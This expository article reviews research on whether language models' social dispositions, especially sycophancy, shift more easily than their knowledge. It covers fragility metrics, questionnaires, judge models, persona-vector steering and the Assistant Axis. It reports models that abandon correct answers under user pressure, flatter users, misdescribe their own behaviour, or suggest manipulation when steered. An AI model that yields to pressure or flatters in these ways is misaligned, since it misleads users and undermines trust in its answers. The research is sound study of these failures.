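# How easily a language model's persona and social dispositions shift, compared with its knowledge and skills

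## What is compared: character, knowledge and skill

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants also give them a character, such as a default manner, a degree of warmth, and a readiness or reluctance to contradict the user. The same models contain a lot of factual knowledge and can translate, calculate and write code. Whether their character changes more easily than their knowledge and skills is an empirical question. It matters in practice because developers often retrain models and users may talk to them for hours.

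In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) recorded a case in which a model changed its answer when challenged, although its reasoning still reached the right one. They gave a multiple-choice question about the location of tonsillar tissue to Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The user then asked "Are you sure?" and repeated the question, without adding any relevant information. The written reasoning went through the options again and ended on C, the right option, but the model then answered D. Across two sets of multiple-choice questions, the reasoning still ended on the right option in about half of the cases where Qwen3-32B first gave in to a challenge. Most of the solid data comes from this one family of models.

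### How a model acquires knowledge and a manner

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. To compute these probabilities, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The computation depends on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are billions of numbers set during training and fixed while the model runs.

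Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in text, often across 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course on training chat models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model needs some grasp of multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. It also needs some model of the character to continue a story about a man who secretly wants the job his friend is applying for. Pretraining therefore supplies facts, skills and a large stock of characters, or personas.

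Pretraining alone does not make a model behave like an assistant. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares how two models continue the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush. Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, then runs on into the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later training stages, gives Bush's dates in office and stops, as if it had been asked a question.

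Post-training covers everything that makes that difference. Its first step is usually supervised fine-tuning: people or other models write example answers, and the model trains to reproduce them token by token. (Fine-tuning by itself means any further training of an existing model on a comparatively small dataset.) Training on human preferences comes next. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

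P(annotators prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant toward high-scoring answers, less a penalty for straying from the model it started as. Where a machine can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers also reward correct results directly.

Much of a model's manner comes from preference training. In Lambert's example, a user is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. One answer tells them to practise and stop overthinking it, while another first acknowledges the stress and then gives much the same advice. Some developers also use character training, described in the RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character*, which is post-training aimed more at the manner of a response than its content. Together, these methods produce the Assistant persona,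 the model's default helpful character. A developer can adjust this persona without further training through the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation.

Post-training can change a model's knowledge or skill as well as its character, as Lambert argues. When the Allen Institute for AI reworked the post-training of its small model OLMoE Instruct and left most of the pretraining alone, the model's average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. The stage in which a model learned a trait is therefore a poor guide to whether that trait is character, knowledge or skill.

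### Three kinds of trait

The difference between what a system can do and what it tends to do is a better guide. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) defines this difference precisely. Increasing a capability never lowers the chance of success on a task that needs it. A propensity is a systematic tendency, and too much or too little of it can make the result worse. For example, better arithmetic never hurts an assistant that plans budgets, but being more accommodating helps only until the assistant starts approving bad budgets.

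Factual knowledge and skill both count as capabilities. Knowledge is stored information, such as the capital of France. A skill is a procedure that works on new material, such as multiplying two numbers or repairing a program the model has not seen before. They need to be measured separately because a disturbance could erase particular facts without affecting the procedures, or the reverse.

Social dispositions are the propensities that concern how a model deals with people. They include warmth, agreeableness (the personality dimension that covers warmth, cooperation and avoidance of conflict), and sycophancy, the excessive accommodation of a user's beliefs, wishes or self-image at the expense of sound judgment. Models also have other propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 28, including agreeableness, risk aversion, the need for achievement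 and respect for tradition. An experiment that shifts agreeableness but not knowledge therefore can't confirm the hypothesis that social dispositions are the most fragile part of a model, because risk aversion might have shifted just as far.

Romero and colleagues also criticize the literature for confusing personality with persona. They define a persona as a bundle of attributes, such as a middle-aged head of a grocery store who likes bowling, and personality factors as the few broad dimensions that shape how the persona comes across. In a chat assistant, a change of persona can change many dispositions at once, but a single disposition can also shift while the model still presents itself as the same helpful assistant.

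### Where the border blurs

Some tests measure both a model's knowledge and its tendency to defer to the user. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, use questions of the form "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." A model that agrees has either failed to retrieve Paris or retrieved it and deferred, and it gets the same score in both cases.

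Researchers usually address this problem by asking each question twice. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ask each multiple-choice question once neutrally and once with a claim supporting the wrong option that another model rated most plausible. They keep only the questions that the tested model answers correctly in the neutral version, and count how often it then switches to that wrong option. This measures factual sycophancy, which is accepting a user's false claim that the model would otherwise reject.

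Even so, the measure partly reflects what a model knows. A model may have been right by only a narrow margin, and as Shapira and colleagues note, one that gives its own answer a higher probability may be harder to sway, no matter who contradicts it. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) addresses part of the problem by letting models answer "Uncertain" and separately counting changes from correct to incorrect, from uncertain to incorrect, and from correct to uncertain. In the last case, the model has abandoned a correct answer without agreeing with the user, and a plain error count would not distinguish this from the other changes.

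When a model defers to a user's wrong answer, it sometimes still favours the right one internally, but not always. In the Qwen3-32B cases where the reasoning stayed right and the answer went wrong, Li and colleagues checked the model's probabilities just before the answer letter and found that the correct letter was still the most probable 84% of the time. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) tracked a model's preference between the right answer and the user's answer layer by layer. The preference for the right answer grew stronger in the middle and later layers when the prompt contained no opinion, but never became strong when the prompt included the user's opinion. The fact may still be in the weights, since the model gives the right answer to the neutral question, but the computation did not get as far as using it when the user's opinion was present.

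Among social dispositions, sycophancy also has to be distinguished from ordinary good manners. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call an answer sycophantic only if the user has given some cue, such as a belief or a self-description; the answer shifts toward that cue; and the shift makes the answer less grounded, less independent or less likely to correct the user. Warmth alone is not sycophancy, and neither is changing an answer in response to new evidence. By this definition, a model can become much warmer without becoming more sycophantic, so warmth and sycophancy need separate scores.

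Yielding on matters of opinion may also differ from yielding on facts. Jeong (2026), in *MTI*, tested ten small models, checking first that a model could do something and then whether it still did it under conflict, and found the two kinds of yielding largely unrelated. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, but the result casts doubt on using a single number for "social fragility".

### A measure of fragility

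To compare traits that come in different units, one needs a common yardstick. For a stated disturbance D, the fragility of a trait is

F = |score after D − score before D| / s,

where s is the ordinary run-to-run standard deviation of the score: the typical distance from the average when somebody repeats the same test on the undisturbed model many times. An F of 1 is a change of the size that mere repetition often produces. An F of 10 is not.

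Repeated runs differ because the software draws tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Jeong sets it to zero, so the model always gives its most probable token. This makes results reproducible, but it also pushes s, the denominator of F, toward zero, which leaves F without a useful value. Estimating s requires either random sampling or several wordings of each question. How far trait tests can be trusted is a large subject in itself.

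In an invented example, an assistant gives way to false claims on 20% of the questions in a sycophancy test before fine-tuning and 35% after. Its score on a knowledge test falls from 80% to 79%. How much more did the social trait change than the knowledge?

| Scale | Change in sycophancy | Change in knowledge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Share of the starting score | 75% | 1.25% | 60 |
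| Log-odds | 0.77 | 0.06 | 12.5 |
| Probit | 0.46 | 0.035 | 13 |
| Run-to-run deviations, if s is 3 points and 0.5 points | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Run-to-run deviations, if s is 5 points and 0.2 points | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |

The second row is the least trustworthy, because its ratio depends on whether one counts correct answers or errors. If the knowledge test is scored by its errors, which rose from 20% to 21%, the proportional change is 5% instead of 1.25%, and the ratio drops from 60 back to 15. A change in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, is the same size either way. Log-odds also have a theoretical basis in the standard model of test-taking that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build on, where the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), with θ the test-taker's ability, b the question's difficulty and a its sharpness. The log-odds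 of success are then a(θ − b), so a given change in ability shifts them by the same amount from any starting point. Percentage points lack this property. A step from 98% to 99% is more than 17 times as large in log-odds as a step from 50% to 51%, so a knowledge score near its ceiling can look steadier in percentage points than it is.

The probit scale, which converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, behaves in much the same way, and it has some empirical support. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how often fine-tuned models show a trained persona inside and outside the training domain. They found that the two rates fall close to a straight line when plotted against each other on this scale.

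In the last row, knowledge becomes the more fragile trait because the noise in the tests differs, although no score has changed. If the random variation is independent from one question to the next, a test with four times as many questions has half the run-to-run deviation, and so twice the fragility, even though the model is the same. Comparing a knowledge test of ten thousand questions with a sycophancy test of two hundred therefore inflates the fragility of knowledge relative to sycophancy about sevenfold. A fair comparison uses tests of similar length, or at least reports the raw change and the noise alongside the ratio.

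The score in the numerator should also measure the behaviour itself, not success at a task that depends on it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues model success as highest in a middle range of a propensity and lower on either side. In their example, a choice between gambles, risk aversion between −3 and 1 tends to produce a good decision, with the peak at −1. A model that moved from −2 to 0 would succeed exactly as often as before, even though its disposition had shifted a long way.

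### What the hypothesis asserts

"Social traits are more fragile" runs together three claims:

1. Under the same disturbance, social traits move further than knowledge and skills.
2. A smaller disturbance is enough to move them.
3. They can move while standard capability tests stay flat.

The claim about distance can hold without the claim about the smallest sufficient disturbance, and vice versa. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hundred training examples shift sycophancy by two run-to-run deviations and ten thousand shift it by three, while knowledge does not change at a hundred and has shifted by eight at ten thousand. Sycophancy shifts after less training, but knowledge ends up shifting further. An experiment that tested only one amount of training could therefore find either one easier to shift, depending on the amount.

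The claim about flat capability tests needs less evidence, since one clean example establishes it. It may be just as possible for a disturbance to change a model's facts and leave its manner alone. If both occur, the traits are separable, but that doesn't yet show which shifts more easily. The result also depends on what the capability test can detect. For instance, the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer mostly kept their scores on standard tests but made more mistakes elsewhere. A test that doesn't include a user can't detect a fault that appears only when a user pressures the model.

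Disturbances come in several kinds, each with its own measure of size. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training on data, and its size is the number of examples or passes through them. Conversation changes only the text in front of the model, through a system prompt, a long exchange or pressure. Jeong's opinion test applies pressure in five steps, from polite disagreement through appeals to authority and emotion to a challenge to the model's competence, and the size is the number of steps the model withstands. Experimenters can also change the network directly. They can steer it by adding a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model runs, or they can set chosen weights to zero, as Shapira and colleagues do with weights that support sycophancy.

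Nobody can say how many rounds of "Are you sure?" equal a thousand training examples, so a ranking of how easily traits shift holds only for one kind of disturbance at a time. The ranking also depends on what the disturbance is meant to change. A dataset of warm replies is designed to change warmth, so it will probably shift warmth more than knowledge of chemistry. The comparison is informative when the training has nothing to do with either trait, or when experimenters put equal effort into changing each.

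## Measuring a disposition, and the noise in the measurement

Agreeableness and sycophancy are harder to measure than knowledge because they have no answer key that would lead two graders to the same result. Researchers infer them from how a model describes itself, what it does in a staged situation, or how a reader rates its text. Each method can show a change when the model's behavior has stayed the same, or miss a real change. Some of the apparent instability of social traits may therefore come from the tests.

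### Questionnaires

A personality questionnaire gives the model statements such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" and asks how far it agrees, usually from 1 to 5. The experimenter reverses the scores of negatively worded items and averages the items that belong to each trait. Most studies use the Big Five, a set of broad traits from human psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The usual check on such a scale is Cronbach's alpha,

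α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score),

where k is the number of items. Alpha is close to 1 when the items rise and fall together. Nothing in the formula refers to behaviour, so a scale can pass this check and still predict nothing.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, lists faults that earlier researchers found when they gave human questionnaires to models. Models tend to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which causes an error of up to 1.5 points. Paraphrasing a prompt can nearly invert a model's profile. As a questionnaire goes on, answers drift toward the socially desirable end by as much as 1.2 standard deviations. Question order can also shift a profile, as it did in *CAPE* (2025) for Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B but not for two GPT models. All four models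 are now old.

One possible explanation for these results is that the questions were written for people. Contreras therefore wrote 300 new items about model behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item 30 times to 25 models. The answers fell into five traits with alphas of at least 0.93, and scores barely varied between runs. Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to everyday prompts and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five traits. The average correlation between a model's self-description and the human ratings was 0.09. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain such a low correlation, because a perfect questionnaire could still have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 given the ratings' reliability. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded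 than average.

The only partial exception was verbosity, at 0.40, and even there self-description hardly predicted how many words a model wrote. With only 25 models, a modest correlation for any single trait could go unnoticed. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the fragility measure, which divides a change by the ordinary variation between runs. Self-descriptions vary little between runs, so any shift in them looks large on that scale, whether or not the model's behavior has changed.

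### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test puts the model in a situation and records its choice. To measure sycophancy, *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. The model answers a moral dilemma on its own, then answers it again after seeing a user's opposing opinion. The score is the share of dilemmas on which it switches. This measures only a narrow kind of conduct, because moral dilemmas have no agreed answer and a model that switches has yielded on an opinion rather than a fact.

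Han and colleagues ran this test and four others with 12 post-trained models, 27 times each. The other four covered risk-taking, stereotyping and two forms of honesty. They then checked whether questionnaire scores predicted the results. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of links were in the human direction.

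The same researchers told the models to be agreeable, then tried to predict from the models' scores whether the instruction was present. In a logistic regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness raised the log-odds that it was present by 3.6 to 4.4, depending on how the persona was worded. For sycophantic behaviour, the figure was between −0.05 and 0.32. The first regression also included five other traits, so the two are not quite alike, but the gap is very wide. The persona greatly changed how agreeable the models said they were but had little effect on how often they gave way.

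In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether the Big Five predict models' behaviour poorly because the traits are too broad. Broad traits also predict specific acts poorly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. They added questionnaires based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which measure attitudes and intentions toward one specific act. Each questionnaire had two opposed versions. For sycophancy, one was about using independent judgement and the other about deferring when uncertain. They tested 11 models on sycophancy, risk-taking, honesty (here, how well stated confidence matches accuracy) and implicit bias. They ran each model in 54 conditions, combining three temperatures, three random seeds, three system prompts and the two questionnaire versions.

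When the questionnaire and the sycophancy test were in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.47, about as strongly as they do in people. Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour. When the test was in a new conversation, the correlation for sycophancy fell to −0.07, while the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53.

To find out why, Kocielnik and colleagues correlated each model's behaviour in the shared conversation with its behaviour in the fresh one:

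| Behaviour | Correlation between the two set-ups |
|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.98 |
| Honesty | 0.45 |
| Risk-taking | 0.41 |
| Sycophancy, all models | −0.02 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen3-235B | −0.96 |
| Sycophancy, Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.90 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.89 |

The switching rates are easier to interpret than the correlations. With the questionnaire about independent judgement still in the conversation, the models gave way on almost no dilemmas, and 99.7% of runs were at the bottom of the scale. In a fresh conversation, several of the same models gave way on 75% to 100% of the dilemmas.

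Random noise does not produce a reversal like that. The questionnaire itself changed the model's behavior, because a model that has just rated a policy tends to adopt it. More repetitions would only have made each of the two contradictory results look more reliable. This is some evidence that sycophancy is fragile, since a few rating questions moved it across most of the scale while implicit bias hardly changed. But it also means that an experimenter who gave the questionnaire before fine-tuning and left it out afterwards would record a collapse of independence even if the training had no effect.

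The choice of questions adds more variation. Schessl (2026), in *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading*, analysed conversations from SYCON-Bench, a test in which a user pushes back over five turns. In the part where the user's question contains a false assumption, 17 models were tested on 200 topics and gave way in about two thirds of conversations. The variance between topics was more than seven times the variance between models, so a score on such a test depends far more on which falsehoods the experimenter picked than on which model was tested. In debates about opinions, the model mattered about as much as the topic or more, depending on the estimation method.

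### Judge models

Most behavior worth measuring appears in free text, which is slow and expensive for people to rate. Researchers therefore give the text and a description of the trait to another language model, which returns a label or a score. These judge models can rate thousands of answers, including late parts of long conversations that questionnaires don't cover.

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) used both methods on the same conversations. They gave seven models personas with weak, moderate or strong signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Clinicians have matching forms for this condition, one for the patient and one for an observer. Each model described its working day to a neutral partner over 18 turns and filled in the patient's form at turns 6, 12 and 18. Three judge models filled in the observer's form from the transcript.

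On a scale from 0 to 36, models with strong personas rated themselves 28.2 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18, while observers' ratings of them fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The observers' ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and only 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model filling in the questionnaire still has the persona description in its context, so it can answer from that description however it has recently behaved. Even models with no persona rated themselves 14.9, while observers rated them 1.4. A questionnaire would thus have exaggerated the effect of Han and colleagues' agreeable persona and missed the fading of these ones.

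The observers' figures are also open to doubt. Agreement among the three judges, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. Five psychologists had confirmed the judges' ratings very closely, but only on 20 short narratives, not on the later turns of a conversation, where the judges disagreed most. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also note that the conversation may have moved to subjects that gave the persona less chance to show, or that judges may rate longer transcripts differently.

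Judge models have biases that repetition does not remove. In Contreras's data, their ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. On responsiveness, a trait close to general helpfulness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the judge models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who checked the questionnaire only against judge models would have concluded that it worked.

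A judge also needs to know what would have been appropriate. Warm congratulations suit a child who has solved an easy sum, but not an engineer. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define excess praise as

max(0, P − W),

where P is the praise in the answer and W the praise that the user's contribution warrants, which rises the further the contribution exceeds what one would expect of that user. They tested how well this measure separated answers that annotators had called excessive from the rest. The figure they report is the probability that an excessive answer scores higher than an acceptable one, so 0.5 is guessing. Their measure reached 0.919, and GPT-5.4 as an ordinary judge 0.700. Part of that advantage comes from fitting the measure to the researchers' own annotations, though they tested it on separate ones. The underlying judgement is contestable even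 among people. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled answers for excessive praise agreed with each other only moderately, and somewhat less with the researchers.

The usual statistic for such agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The teachers' kappa was 0.58. Schessl had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the same conversations and found a kappa of 0.88 on whether a model had abandoned its side in a debate, but only 0.36 on whether it had accepted a false assumption. The samples were small, at 50 conversations each, but with agreement as low as 0.36, the choice of judge could decide the result of a factual sycophancy test.

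Some of this disagreement comes from the concept of sycophancy itself. Schessl cites a survey in which 94.3% of experts called AI sycophancy a problem, but their agreement on individual cases was only 0.184 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, and no research on whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, have since developed a scale for social sycophancy and validated it using methods from psychological testing.

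### Sycophancy is not one quantity

If flattery and agreement with false claims came from one underlying tendency, changing one would change the other. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues tested this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) using a model's internal activations. They collected responses in which the model agreed with a user's false claim, agreed with a true one, or praised the user. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activation in responses without it from the average in responses with it. They then steered the model along the resulting direction while it answered new questions, and counted all three behaviours.

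In Qwen3-30B, steering toward false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the steered layers, and changed the other two behaviours by no more than about 1 point each. Steering toward praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the others by less than half a point. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering toward praise changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9 points.

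Most of these questions were simple sums and facts, and the praise followed set patterns ("You are fantastic"), which may make the behaviours look more distinct than they are in ordinary use. On harder questions about popular misconceptions, steering toward false agreement still changed false agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed the other behaviours. That is enough to reject the idea that a single mechanism controls all sycophancy, but it does not show that the behaviours change independently under a less precise intervention, such as fine-tuning.

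Sycophancy may divide more finely. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between a model that stops correcting a false claim and one that gives up a neutral position to endorse the user's opinion. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) prompted a model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A simple classifier could tell the three styles apart perfectly from the model's activations, but two judge models that read only the answers identified the style less than 58% of the time. Users may therefore not notice a distinction that exists inside the model.

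Outward behaviour also comes apart in places. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini system prompts that made it objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these personas with the model's default:

| Test | Objective | Default | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with no user opinions | 53.0% | 54.3% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
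| Still correct after repeated pressure on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 81.9% | 59.6% | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Feedback judged more positive once the user says they like the work | 65.2% | 94.7% | 91.6% | 90.4% |

The strongly sycophantic persona abandoned far more correct answers under pressure than the default did, but it was no more likely to flatter work that the user liked. If anything, the default flattered slightly more. The objective persona did best on both measures, so the two behaviours are somewhat related, and flattery rates above 90% leave little room for differences at the top. Among the other three personas, however, resistance to pressure did not predict flattery. An intervention can likewise appear to change one kind of sycophancy easily and another very little, and a single score would average the two.

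The table also shows knowledge staying flat while resistance to pressure falls sharply, as the fragility hypothesis predicts. This is weak support, because the strong persona's prompt explicitly instructed the model to move toward the user's view when the user pushed back.

### What this does to a comparison with knowledge

Knowledge tests are noisy too, but their answer key stays the same when the model changes. A judge's error rate can change with the model, and its errors can make a disposition seem more or less fragile than it is.

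Suppose that a judge catches 80% of sycophantic answers and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If the true rate of sycophancy is p, the judge reports

0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

A true rise from 20% to 35% then appears as a rise from 32% to 41%, so the judge's mistakes hide 6 of the 15 points. Suppose instead that fine-tuning makes the answers warmer but no more sycophantic, and the judge mistakes warmth for sycophancy more often, so its false alarm rate rises from 20% to 30%. The reported rate then rises from 32% to 40%, although the true rate is still 20%. A larger sample of answers would not correct either error.

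Noise that varies from run to run increases the denominator of the fragility measure, which makes a trait look less fragile. If the experimenter runs each test only once and reports the raw difference, the same noise can be mistaken for a real shift.

A fair test therefore starts with repeated runs of the undisturbed model, using several wordings of each question, to measure how much the score varies without any disturbance. It also needs a control that differs from the disturbance only in the part under study. For fine-tuning, the control is a second copy of the model trained on the same amount of neutral data; for a long conversation, it is a conversation of equal length made up of neutral filler. Questionnaires should not be given in the same conversation as the test. The score should be based on the model's behavior, with separate counts for yielding on facts, yielding on opinions, and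 praise. If the answers are free text, at least two judge models from different developers should rate them without knowing which model wrote each one. People should also check a sample of answers from both before and after the disturbance, because checking only the earlier ones would not catch a judge whose errors change along with the model's manner.

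## Character traits as directions inside the network

Questionnaires and judge models measure a disposition from a model's outputs. When the model's weights are public, researchers can also record its activations while it writes. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction among those activations. The further an activation lies along this direction, the more strongly the answer tends to show the trait, so researchers can use the direction to measure the trait. They can also strengthen the trait by pushing activations along the direction. This suggests an argument for the fragility hypothesis, since a disposition that one added vector can overturn does not seem very stable.

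### Extracting a persona vector

Each activation in a large model is a list of several thousand numbers, so it is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. The idea that directions in such a space carry meaning goes back, according to Lambert, to Word2vec, an early program that represented each word as a list of numbers. Taking the list for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen".

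To find the direction for a trait, researchers start from its name and a short description. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposed system prompts. For sycophancy, a pair might be an instruction to please the user and an instruction to put accuracy first. The model under study then answers the same questions under both prompts. A judge model scores how strongly each answer shows the trait, so the researchers can discard answers that don't follow their prompt.

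For each remaining answer, they average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of the answer. They average because a persona belongs to a response as a whole and not to any single token, as *SYNC* (2026) explains. The persona vector is the difference between the averages of the two groups:

v = (1/n₊) Σ a₊ − (1/n₋) Σ a₋,

where a₊ stands for the activations of the n₊ answers that show the trait and a₋ for those of the n₋ answers that do not. The subtraction cancels what the two groups have in common, such as the subject of the questions. It does not cancel anything else that differs between them. If the sycophantic answers are also longer and more cheerful, length and cheerfulness become part of the vector.

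Once they have the vector, researchers can use it as a monitor by computing the projection of a new activation h, which is its position along v:

p = (h · v) / |v|,

where h · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and |v| is the length of v. According to Lambert, the projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the coming answer will show the trait, before the model has written a word. Steering uses the same vector to change the answer. At every token, the software replaces h with

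h + αv,

where a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it.

Suppose each activation in a network had only two numbers. Two sycophantic answers have the activations (3, 4) and (5, 2), with mean (4, 3). Two candid answers have (0, −2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, −1). The persona vector is then (4, 3) − (1, −1) = (3, 4), which has length 5. If a new prompt produces h = (2, 1), its projection onto this vector is (2 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 2. The sycophantic mean has a projection of 4.8 and the candid mean −0.2, so the new activation lies a little less than halfway from candid to sycophantic.

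Steering with α = 0.5 moves h to (3.5, 3), where the projection is 4.5, close to the sycophantic mean. Steering with α = −0.5 moves it to (0.5, −1), where the projection is −0.5. Steering moves h only along v, so in principle it can change one trait and leave everything else alone. But in a real network, the later layers combine all the coordinates, so side effects are common.

Within a limited range, the effect of steering often grows smoothly with its strength, α. Lambert describes a model steered toward "evil" whose advice becomes slightly less ethical at α = 0.5. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm. In another experiment that Lambert reports, with one vector for each end of each Big Five trait, personality scores rose almost exactly in proportion to α for nine of the ten vectors. But the evidence on personality is mixed. *Activation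 Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites one study in which Big Five directions detected traits well but were weaker at steering them, and another in which the directions were not independent of one another.

A projection and a judge's score can also give conflicting results for the same answers. In a student experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered science questions after a user had stated the wrong answer. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and penalized deference, which a judge model scored from 0 to 100. In two training runs, the deference score fell by 4.4 and 7.5 points, while the projection onto the sycophancy vector rose by 0.29 and 0.22. When the student added the projection to the penalty, the projection fell by more than one standard deviation, but the deference score did not change significantly.

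The rise in the first two runs was only about a tenth of the projection's ordinary spread between prompts, and the experiment covered one model, one trait and one kind of task. The result is still a reason not to treat a shift in projection as proof of a shift in disposition, because training can change either measure without changing the other.

### The Assistant Axis

While a persona vector isolates a single trait, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters in *The Assistant Axis* to find where a model's default character lies among them. They studied three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). With help from another language model, they wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit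 for others' work. Each model answered every question under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role.

A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model was fully, partly or not in the role. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations of the "fully" and "partly" answers separately, and kept every average based on at least ten answers. This gave them 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining spread, and so on. Although the space has thousands of dimensions, only 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance between roles. In ordinary chat, the components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variance, and the rest probably reflects the content and wording of the answers.

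The first component ranged from bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The order of the roles was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues found that the default assistant was at the consultants' end, only 3% of the full range from the edge. On the next nine components, it was between 27% and 50% of the range from the nearest edge.

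The analysis found the first component without using the default assistant's activations, so the assistant's extreme position on it is a real finding. The interpretation of that position is less certain, because the analysis included separate vectors for full and partial performances of the same role. The component may therefore partly measure how fully the model took on any given role.

For later experiments, Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis by a simple subtraction:

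v_axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the fully played roles.

The researchers compared the direction they got by subtraction with the first component, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. At the middle layer, the similarity was above 0.71 in every model. They recommend the subtraction for other models, because the first component might be a different direction there. They also found the axis in models that had only been pretrained, and saw models move along it during conversations.

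Lu and colleagues tested the axis's effect using 50 roles close to the assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger. Without steering, the models usually accepted these roles but still described themselves as an AI. The researchers then steered the models away from the assistant end while asking questions such as "What is your name?"

Under steering, Qwen, Llama and Gemma all became more likely to answer as somebody else. When prompted to act as a debugger, Qwen first identified itself as Qwen, a language model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. Under moderate steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Under stronger steering, it said it was C-17, who prayed to "the god of the code". Qwen was the most likely of the three to invent a human life, while Gemma more often took on nonhuman identities and Llama took on both kinds equally often. Under the most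 extreme steering, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose.

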